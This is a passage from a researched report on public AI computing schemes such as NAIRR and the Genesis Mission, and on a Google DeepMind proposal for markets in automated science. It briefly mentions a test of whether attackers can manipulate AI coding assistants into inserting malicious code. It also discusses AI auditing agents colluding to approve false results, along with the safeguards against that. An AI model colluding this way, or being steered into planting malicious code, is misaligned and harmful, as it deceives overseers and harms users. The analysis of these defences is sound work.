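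NAIRR supplies commercial models as well as processors. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* counts 28 private contributors, including Anthropic and OpenAI. But the contributions are voluntary, and companies can suspend them. Dahan and colleagues' slides from January 2026 list the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google under the heading "On Pause".

The companies also have a say in the matching, because every organisation that provides resources has a representative on the committee. A researcher who wants to look for faults in a company's model may therefore have to show the plan to that company first. Applicants can hide their proposals from companies by asking only for government-funded resources, but then they can't use the donated commercial models.

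Outside researchers have used NAIRR to check AI systems. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, for example, tested whether an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code into otherwise normal-looking programs. NAIRR also supports the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project to let American researchers examine what happens inside large models, whereas ordinary paying customers of a closed model see only its answers.

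NSF has begun to turn the pilot into a permanent service. In September it awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The money pays for coordination, a single portal, training and user support, so it won't shorten the queue for processors. More capacity should come from a $457 million supercomputing facility led by the University of Texas at Austin, which Antypas expected to open in the 2027 fiscal year. NSF also has a programme for state and regional hubs.

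### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The Department of Energy leads it and gives selected teams research grants along with computing. The department set the smaller awards at $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months and the larger ones at $6 million to $15 million over three years. Teams from universities, companies and the department's own national laboratories could apply.

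The Department of Energy selected 278 Genesis Mission projects in July 2026. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to its announcement, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The department could still withdraw a selection during negotiations.

Competition was much stiffer than for NAIRR. *Genesis Mission highlights research advancements* reports more than 5,000 submissions to the first call, which would make the July success rate less than 6%. If those submissions include preliminary applications, the rate for full applications would be higher. The call opened in March, so the first successful teams waited about four months. Twelve larger teams waited until 8 October, when the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*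 (2026) named them and gave their total funding as $159 million. UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science* reports first-year spending of $434 million on 297 grants.

Teams also get access to a shared platform with supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI agents. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) describes a gateway that lets them use a frontier model of their choice without buying access themselves. The Department of Energy showed the platform in a pre-recorded video in July. The first round of funding gives 342 organisations access, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). The department says it will open parts of the platform to other qualified researchers and companies.

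Much larger figures for the programme are based on promises. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) adds up commitments from more than 15 agencies, including data and facilities as well as research awards. IFP found that most of the money for the first awards came from the department's regular budget. The administration had asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new office to support Genesis and build AI supercomputers. When IFP wrote, the House of Representatives had signalled that it would not fund the request, and the Senate hadn't decided.

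### California, Britain and the European Union

CalCompute is a proposed public computing cluster in California. SB 53, the state's law on frontier models, calls for a consortium to design it and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The University of California is the law's preferred site for the cluster, but the law doesn't fund its construction.

The largest machine in Britain's AI Research Resource, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Grace Hopper chips. That is four times the number of newer processors on NAIRR's list. The United States has larger public machines outside that list, including at the Department of Energy's laboratories, but they have their own application procedures.

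The EU's AI factories combine supercomputers with training and technical support. By October 2025 the EU had chosen 19. JUPITER, the German supercomputer used by one of them, has about 24,000 Grace Hopper chips, though it also runs climate models and other scientific simulations. The factories focus particularly on start-ups and small companies. RAISE, the EU's initiative for AI in science, is meant to bring together computing, data, funding and skilled people for researchers. It began as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million.

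The British and European figures in the table date from 2025.

| Scheme | In operation | Planned or promised | Main users | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | 1,360 newer processors and about 2,100 others, plus company donations | New supercomputing facility, regional hubs | US-based researchers and teachers | Yes, donated by companies |
| Genesis Mission | 297 grants, with platform access for the teams | Wider access to the platform, more autonomous laboratories | Selected American teams | Yes, through a shared gateway |
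| CalCompute | No cluster | A design for one | To be settled | To be settled |
| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 processors in Bristol, and a smaller machine in Cambridge | Twentyfold expansion by 2030 | British researchers and small companies | Mainly processors |
| EU AI factories | Several supercomputers, including JUPITER | "Gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each | European companies and researchers | Mainly processors |
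| RAISE | €107 million pilot | €600 million to give scientists more computing | European researchers | Mainly funding and coordination |

### What an allocation buys

NAIRR measures much of its computing in GPU-hours, which the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines as running time multiplied by the number of processors. CSET estimated that projects had a total of about 3.3 million hours. Split equally among the 350 projects approved by April 2025, that would be about 9,400 hours each. The two figures may come from different dates, and some of the hours are for whole machines, so this average is only a rough guide to a typical allocation.

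At $2 an hour, 10,000 hours are worth $20,000. Suppose a university team could spend that on GPT-6 Astra, and that each attempt at one of Bloom's 68 conjectures cost $300, the limit in Epoch AI's first test. The team could afford 66 attempts, not quite one for each conjecture. Suppose a company makes 20 attempts at each, which would cost

68 × 20 × $300 = $408,000.

Suppose also that ten of the conjectures are within the model's reach, and that each attempt at one of them has a 10% chance of success. The university team can expect to solve about one. The company can expect to solve

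10 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) ≈ 8.8.

The company spends about 20 times as much as the university and solves about nine times as many problems, so it pays more than twice as much per solution. But the university can't afford to keep trying after a failure. If the company owns the model, it also pays only the running costs, which are probably well below the price it charges customers.

In practice the team can't exchange an allocation of processor time for access to Astra, but it could run an open-weight model instead. On a server with eight processors, 10,000 GPU-hours last 1,250 hours. If the server can support 20 agents at once, the team gets 25,000 agent-hours, enough for 347 attempts of up to 72 hours, or about five for each conjecture. That is far more than it could buy from OpenAI, but it only helps if the model can solve the problems. Four of the five closed models in Epoch AI's first test solved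 none, so a weaker model might well use up the whole allocation without producing a proof. For such a project, a few thousand dollars of access to the best model could be more useful than a large block of processor time.

### Is computing the main shortage?

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, wants governments, funders and AI developers to share computing and data with more researchers, for example through regional hubs modelled on the CERN physics laboratory. It argues that this would make access fairer across institutions and disciplines, and would let more scientists check published results. Scientists who can't afford to rerun a complex model can't tell whether its published results are right.

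IFP doubts that the government can compete with industry on computing. It suggests the Department of Energy might do better by coordinating others and reducing the risk of their investments than by trying to lead alone. It also thinks Genesis had too many goals, 26 at the time, and points out that the Manhattan Project had one. The White House has since expanded the list to 33, according to GovCIO Media.

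The size of the gap is a good argument against training frontier models on public clusters, but a weaker one against using the clusters to check results, which often costs much less. A single NAIRR allocation could pay for thousands of runs like CodeEvolve's $6 circle-packing search. Universities also work on problems that no company expects to profit from.

A more awkward objection is that public schemes may strengthen the companies they are supposed to balance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia are among at least 24 organisations that have signed agreements with the Department of Energy over Genesis. Members of its consortium are expected to contribute computing, expertise or use of their models in return for access to the department's data, staff and facilities. IFP supports such partnerships but warns against simply handing public money and data to industry. Companies may also supply the computing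 itself, since the Department of Energy (2026) includes commercial cloud providers in the platform's design.

A government that builds its own cluster will probably still buy the chips from Nvidia, but it can decide who uses them and for how long. Donated cloud time is less dependable for researchers, as NAIRR's paused services show. Open-weight models further reduce dependence on companies. Argonne National Laboratory's Genesis programme for these models invites researchers to apply with scientific work that standard AI tests represent poorly.

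Other shortages may matter more than a shortage of processors. When NSF asked researchers about obstacles, they named the lack of large datasets in their fields, the work of cleaning data, and the difficulty of using sensitive data lawfully. IFP notes that some sciences still lack the data or instruments that AI would need. The Royal Society says access to AI doesn't guarantee good use of it, and wants training for scientists, including in how to recognise when a project needs a specialist.

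How much extra computing helps depends on the field. In mathematics it allows more attempts, although someone still has to read the proofs. In drug research, where laboratory work limits the pace, more processors would mainly produce more hypotheses for the same laboratory to test. The White House has promised autonomous laboratories that scientists can run from anywhere in the country. These could help biologists and chemists at small universities more than another computing cluster would, provided the laboratories identify what they make more accurately than the A-Lab did in 2023.

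Public computing also can't replace information that a company keeps private. Researchers couldn't use a public cluster to determine whether Mestre's drafts influenced Claude, or how much Google's scheduling rule saves. The Royal Society suggests that policymakers consider requiring companies to responsibly release the benchmarks, training data and methods behind the research they lead. Companies would resist, but this would help outside researchers check their claims more than a larger computing allocation would.

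### Researchers in poorer countries

National schemes do little for scientists in other countries. NAIRR requires every user on a project to work through an organisation based in the United States, so a biologist in Malawi couldn't log in even as a partner in an American team's project. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu of the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only about 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, so most governments would have to build their first one or rent computing abroad.

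Commercial prices are also harder to afford on a lower income. Ganesan's $180 for six days of research would be more than a third of a month's pay for a scientist who earns $500 a month. Open-weight models are free to download, but the larger ones need expensive hardware and a reliable electricity supply. The Royal Society recommends tools that work in settings with few resources, open repositories for data and software, and documentation that helps researchers adapt models to local needs. These measures cost less than a supercomputer and would help most with smaller models.

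There is some evidence that cheap AI tools have reduced the disadvantage of researchers who aren't native English speakers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, looked for signs of AI-assisted writing in about two million preprints. Researchers at Asian institutions posted 43% to 89% more papers, depending on the preprint server, after they apparently began to use language models. The increase was smaller for likely native English speakers, which suggests that the models mainly removed a language barrier. More papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries, and the method can't identify every author who used AI.

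Other evidence suggests a wider gap between scientists who use AI and those who don't. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed more than 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may have been more likely to adopt AI, so the tools didn't necessarily cause the whole difference. The range of topics also shrank by about 5%, because research using AI tended to concentrate where data were already plentiful. That could lead researchers to neglect diseases and crops that matter mainly in poorer countries, where less data has been collected.

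Both studies mostly cover work from before research agents could run long projects. Using a language model to improve a manuscript costs a few dollars, so a scientist in Malawi can benefit almost as much as one in California. An agent that needs hundreds of attempts, or a robotic laboratory to test its ideas, gives a much larger advantage to researchers who can pay for them.

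## A Google DeepMind proposal for markets in automated science

Public computing lets more researchers use automated tools, but someone still has to test the results and answer for mistakes. In September 2026, Nenad Tomašev and six colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one system to address access, testing and accountability. Their paper, *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, describes markets in which AI agents and people would trade ideas, data, computing and laboratory time. The seller of a finding would receive part of the payment only after an independent laboratory had repeated the experiment. Parts of the design have precedents, but nobody appears to have tried the whole system.

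### Cheap ideas and expensive tests

If an agent can write a thousand plausible hypotheses for less than the cost of one experiment, the hard part is choosing which to test. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of drug development, where the inflation-adjusted cost of an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years despite better computational design, and one estimate puts it at $2.6 billion. Money can't remove some delays, such as the one or more seasons a drought-resistant crop needs to grow. AI could even worsen the shortage of clinical trial participants if it produces treatments for ever smaller groups of patients, since each trial would have fewer people to recruit from.

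Grant committees, peer review and tenure already determine who gets money and laboratory time in science. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that these methods can keep up with agents that produce proposals continuously, so they suggest using prices to allocate these resources.

### Four stages from idea to payment

The table follows an invented case, in which an agent proposes that a cheap existing compound protects wheat from a fungus.

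| Stage | What happens | In the wheat example |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | A permanent ledger stores a digital fingerprint of the agent's prompt, working material and experimental plan | The agent's owner can prove that the plan existed on 3 March |
| Forecasting | Other AI agents stake computing credits on whether the idea is sound and practical | The market puts the chance of success at 30% |
| Trading | A laboratory buys rights to the idea as a digital token with a licence attached | A contract laboratory buys the right to test the compound |
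| Payment | A smart contract, a program that makes a payment when set conditions are met, releases royalties after a successful test | The owner receives a share of the income |

The fingerprint doesn't show where the agent got the plan, so it couldn't have settled whether Mestre's drafts influenced Claude.

There is good evidence that people can forecast which findings will replicate. In one trial, 162 social scientists traded on whether 41 published online experiments would replicate. Researchers then repeated the 12 experiments with the highest prices and the 12 with the lowest. Ten of the first group replicated, compared with four of the second. However, the traders were judging finished studies, and forecasters have much less information about an untested hypothesis. AI forecasters built on the same model may also make the same mistakes.

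The trial avoided a problem that a working market would have. If laboratories test only the ideas with high prices, nobody finds out which low-priced ideas were right, and the forecasters can't learn from having underrated them. A market would need to pay for some tests of low-priced ideas, perhaps chosen at random.

Forecasts suit research that proves useful quickly. The value of basic science may take decades to emerge, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest rewarding ideas in that field after they have proved useful. Investors could buy shares in the possible reward, which would give the researchers money to continue. Tomašev and colleagues concede that this scheme would require an objective way to measure a discovery's impact, which nobody has.

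### Holding back the royalties

To guard against false claims, Tomašev and colleagues propose a smart contract that would lock up part of the income from a new finding and offer an independent laboratory a bounty to repeat the work. If the replication succeeded, the contract would release the money. If it failed, anyone building on the finding would receive an automatic warning. Whether the scheme works depends on how much is held back, who pays for the bounty and who gets the locked money after a failure, none of which they specify.

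Assume that a finding earns $200,000 in royalties before the replication is complete, that the replication costs $50,000 and always gives the right answer, and that later income doesn't matter. If the contract holds back all the royalties and the seller pays for the replication, the seller's expected profit from a claim with a probability p of being false is

(1 − p) × $200,000 − $50,000.

This falls to zero when p is 75%, so announcing a result is worthwhile unless it is more than 75% likely to be false. The threshold is very different under other arrangements.

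| Share held back | Who pays for the replication | Stake lost if it fails | When announcing stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | The market | None | Only when the claim is certainly false |
| Half | The seller | None | Never |
| All | The seller | None | Above a 75% chance of being false |
| All | The seller | $100,000 | Above a 50% chance of being false |

Holding back half the money deters nobody, because even a seller who knows a claim is false keeps $100,000 and spends only $50,000. The stake has a large effect. In the first section's example, a checker approved 140 results, of which 45 were right. A company that announced all 140 would earn $9 million from the true ones and pay $7 million for replications, for a profit of $2 million. With a $100,000 stake on each result, it would also lose $9.5 million on the 95 false ones, so it would have to select its claims much more carefully.

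A strict rule would also catch much ordinary research. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) attempted to replicate claims from 164 papers and succeeded for 49.3% of them, after weighting for papers with several claims. If every failure meant a false claim, the average paper would roughly break even under the rule with the stake. But a true finding can fail to replicate, and rates in chemistry or biology may differ.

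The hold-back can work only for findings that earn money. OpenAI's proofs earn no royalties, and most of the A-Lab's compounds would not either, so there would be no money to withhold.

### What paid checking has found so far

No trial of withheld royalties appears to have been published, but a few projects have paid people to look for errors. ERROR, a project at the University of Bern, pays experts to examine influential papers and pays more for serious mistakes than for small ones. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* reports that the project aimed to cover 100 papers in four years. ERROR pays authors as well as reviewers, according to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*. For that article, The Transmitter interviewed Russell Poldrack and Jan Wessel about an early review. The reviewer had checked only part of the data, and more mistakes were found later.

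The psychologist Nicholas Coles put a bounty on his own research before publication. Reviewers raised 107 issues, including some major problems and some nitpicks. These projects suggest that payment can get experts to do work they would otherwise put off. But the reviewers examined papers, data and code, which costs far less than repeating an experiment. The researchers whose work was reviewed also cooperated, and a company with $200,000 at stake might not.

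Tomašev and colleagues also propose paying for the results of failed experiments, which laboratories seldom publish. A buyer can't judge the information without seeing it, and has no reason to pay after seeing it, so the paper proposes a registry of fingerprints of experimental settings. An agent planning an experiment could discover that someone had already tried it, then pay to learn the result. A fingerprint changes completely if the temperature differs by one degree, so laboratories would first have to agree on how to describe and round their settings. Payment could also encourage people to run pointless experiments, or to invent failures that mislead a rival. The proposed remedy is again a stake that the seller loses if an audit finds cheating.

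### Can auditing agents collude?

AI agents would design many of the replications and audits, and an auditor might agree to approve a false result in return for a share of the locked money. To prevent this, Tomašev and colleagues would assign auditors by a tamper-proof lottery, hide the seller's identity from them, and require each auditor to commit to a verdict before seeing anyone else's. An agent caught cheating would lose its reputation, its permissions and its institution's stake. The researchers conclude that collusion would be "highly unlikely, and economically unjustified".

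The lottery works well against a small group of cheats. If a company secretly controls 10 of 100 auditors and the market draws three, the company has a majority on the panel 2.6% of the time. But auditors can also make the same mistake without conspiring. If 60 of the 100 run on one model that misses a certain kind of error, they form a majority 65% of the time, and neither the lottery nor the secret verdicts prevent this. The market would have to draw auditors built on different models, and include people. Hiding the seller's name may not help much in a narrow field where only two or three laboratories could have done the work.

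The auditors also have to be competent. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested language models on 83 published papers containing 91 known errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model found about 21% of the errors. Those models are now old, and current ones may do much better, but a market should test them before it lets them release money.

### Who certifies that an experiment took place?

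A smart contract can't directly check what happens in a laboratory. If it pays when someone reports success, people have a reason to invent successes. Designers of such contracts call this the oracle problem.

Invented research is already common. The Australian researcher Adrian Barnett and his colleagues trained a language model to recognise papers that resemble the output of paper mills, companies that sell fake or worthless studies. The model flagged more than 250,000 of 2.6 million cancer papers, according to ČT24's Czech news report *Výzkum analyzoval 2,6 milionu studií o rakovině, každá desátá byla podvodná*. The flagged share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 16% in 2022. Resemblance doesn't prove fraud, but even if only half the flagged papers were fake, that would be a serious problem for a market that pays automatically.

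Tomašev and colleagues want instruments to contain secure chips that sign each raw measurement and attach the time and the instrument's settings. That would make it much harder to enter false data or alter real data later. The chips wouldn't stop someone from putting the wrong sample in a genuine instrument, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that laboratories may need extra monitoring to confirm where a compound came from. Someone also has to certify the instruments and inspect the laboratories. This might be done by a consortium of research institutions, funders and regulators, which the researchers suggest could run the market.

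Signed data wouldn't have prevented the A-Lab's error, because the X-ray patterns were real but misinterpreted. Such data would have helped Leeman and colleagues, who had to recover the measurements from published plots.

### Dividing the credit

The proposal would give each project a provenance record. When a finding earned money, a contract would divide the royalties, based on this record, among the supplier of the data, the developer of the AI model and the expert who directed the work. The record would also help establish who was liable if, for example, a badly specified task damaged a laboratory's equipment.

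A complete log still doesn't determine fair shares. Suppose a discovery worth $100,000 needed both a hospital's data and a company's model. Each party can then claim to have contributed the full amount. A standard method, the Shapley value, would give them $50,000 each, even if the hospital had spent ten years collecting the data and the model had run for ten minutes. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an exact calculation may be impossible for projects with thousands of steps. They also warn that people may be unable to read logs written for machines, and suggest generating readable papers from the logs on demand.

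### Who is the inventor?

A seller needs some right to the idea, and patent law recognises only human inventors. The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this in several countries by filing patent applications for a food container and a flashing light that named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court ruled that an inventor must be a natural person. The European Patent Office and the UK Supreme Court also refused to accept DABUS as an inventor. South Africa granted a patent, but its patent office doesn't examine whether an invention deserves one. Germany's highest civil court let Thaler name himself as the inventor and add that he had used DABUS.

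None of these rulings prevents people from patenting inventions they made with AI's help. The US patent office's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025) applies the same standard to every invention, with or without AI. A person must have conceived the invention, which means they formed a definite idea of the complete, working invention. The office's 2024 guidance had used a test for joint inventors to decide whether a person had contributed enough. That test now applies only when more than one person contributed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Patent and Trademark Office released Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*.

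Lawyers disagree more about what will satisfy the rule than about the rule itself. Mondaq's *USPTO Issues Superseding Guidance on Inventorship for AI-Assisted Inventions* suggests that writing an insightful prompt, or recognising which of an AI system's results is valuable, may now be enough. Mondaq's *USPTO Issues New Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship, Rescinding Its 2024 Guidance* predicts that future cases will depend partly on what "mental picture" people can prove they had at the time.

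The European Patent Office also requires applicants to name a human inventor, but it doesn't check whether that person made the invention. In the DABUS case, its board of appeal said it knew of no case law that would stop the user or owner of an AI system like DABUS from naming himself as the inventor. In practice, a European applicant can usually name the person who ran the agent, unless someone else claims the invention.

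Under the American rule, a competitor could use one of the proposed logs to attack a patent if the log was detailed enough to show that an agent devised the whole invention and its user supplied only the goal. Companies would therefore have a reason to keep vague records, or to have staff enter extra prompts to make the human contribution look larger.

### Would refusing patents lead to secrecy?

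Tomašev and colleagues argue that if companies can't patent what their agents find, they may keep it secret or decline to pay for testing. The argument about secrecy is strongest for methods that a company can use privately, such as a manufacturing process or a way to train AI models. But many companies would keep those methods secret even if they could patent them, because a patent has to disclose the method and competitors' private use of it is hard to detect.

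A drug company can't hide its product in the same way, because regulators need to know what is in a medicine and competitors can analyse it. For drugs, the greater danger is that nobody pays for the trials. But even without a patent, a new chemical drug gets five years of regulatory exclusivity in the United States, whether a person or an AI discovered it. That may be too short for some drugs, but lawmakers could lengthen it without deciding whether a machine can invent.

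The paper's own suggestions include counting people as inventors if they define the problem and steer the agents, and creating new rights for machine-made findings. It also proposes a token for selling a trade secret together with an automatic confidentiality agreement. A laboratory could then buy the secret and test it, but other scientists couldn't check the result unless the agreement allowed independent replication.

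### Buyers with more money

A price reflects what buyers can pay as well as what they need. If 100,000 patients in rich countries would each pay $1,000 for a treatment, it is worth $100 million to a seller. A treatment for 10 million people who can each pay $2 is worth $20 million, so agents looking for profit would work on the first treatment.

Tomašev and colleagues expect this and propose guaranteed payments, adapted from advance market commitments. In 2009 donors committed $1.5 billion to pneumococcal vaccines for poorer countries and paid manufacturers as they supplied doses. Under their proposal, a contract would pay automatically when a laboratory validated a new treatment approach for a neglected disease. A guarantee of $80 million would make the two treatments above equally attractive. But a laboratory result isn't yet a medicine, so donors could spend the whole sum without helping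 a patient. It would be safer to pay most of it for doses delivered and the rest for the laboratory result.

The paper also recommends public computing reserved for basic research, with software that approves small requests at once and refers large or uncertain ones to people. Successful work on neglected diseases could earn vouchers for priority on these machines. A small levy on commercial licences would help pay for basic science, and part of the royalties from discoveries made with public computing would go back to the public clusters. These measures would improve access more than the market itself would, and governments could adopt most of them without creating the market.

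The safeguards against cheating could make inequality worse. A large company can spread its stakes over hundreds of findings, but a university group with a single true finding would lose its $100,000 stake, its $50,000 replication fee and its royalties if the replicating laboratory made a mistake. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that staking favours institutions with plenty of capital and say this is difficult to avoid entirely. A public fund could lend small groups the stake, but it would bear the losses on their false claims.

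### The authors' employer

According to its disclaimer, the paper represents its authors' personal views, but their employer would benefit from parts of the design. The proposed royalty split includes a payment to the developer of the AI model. Google launched a set of research tools called Gemini for Science in May 2026, with business customers already in a private preview, according to Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026). Isomorphic Labs, a drug company spun out of Google DeepMind, also has an interest in how the law treats discoveries made with AI, since it has 17 candidate drugs in development, according to The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*.

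Other measures in the paper, including the levy on licences and antitrust rules for important scientific data, would take money or power from large AI companies. Nobody appears to have published a detailed reply to the proposal yet, including the people who would have to run or pay for such a market.

A research funder could test the central idea without tokens or ledgers. It could withhold part of the payment for 50 projects until another laboratory had repeated the main result, pay for 50 similar projects in the usual way, and replicate all 100. At $50,000 each, the replications would cost $5 million. If half of the ordinary results replicated, the trial would probably detect an increase to 75% but most likely miss an increase to 60%.
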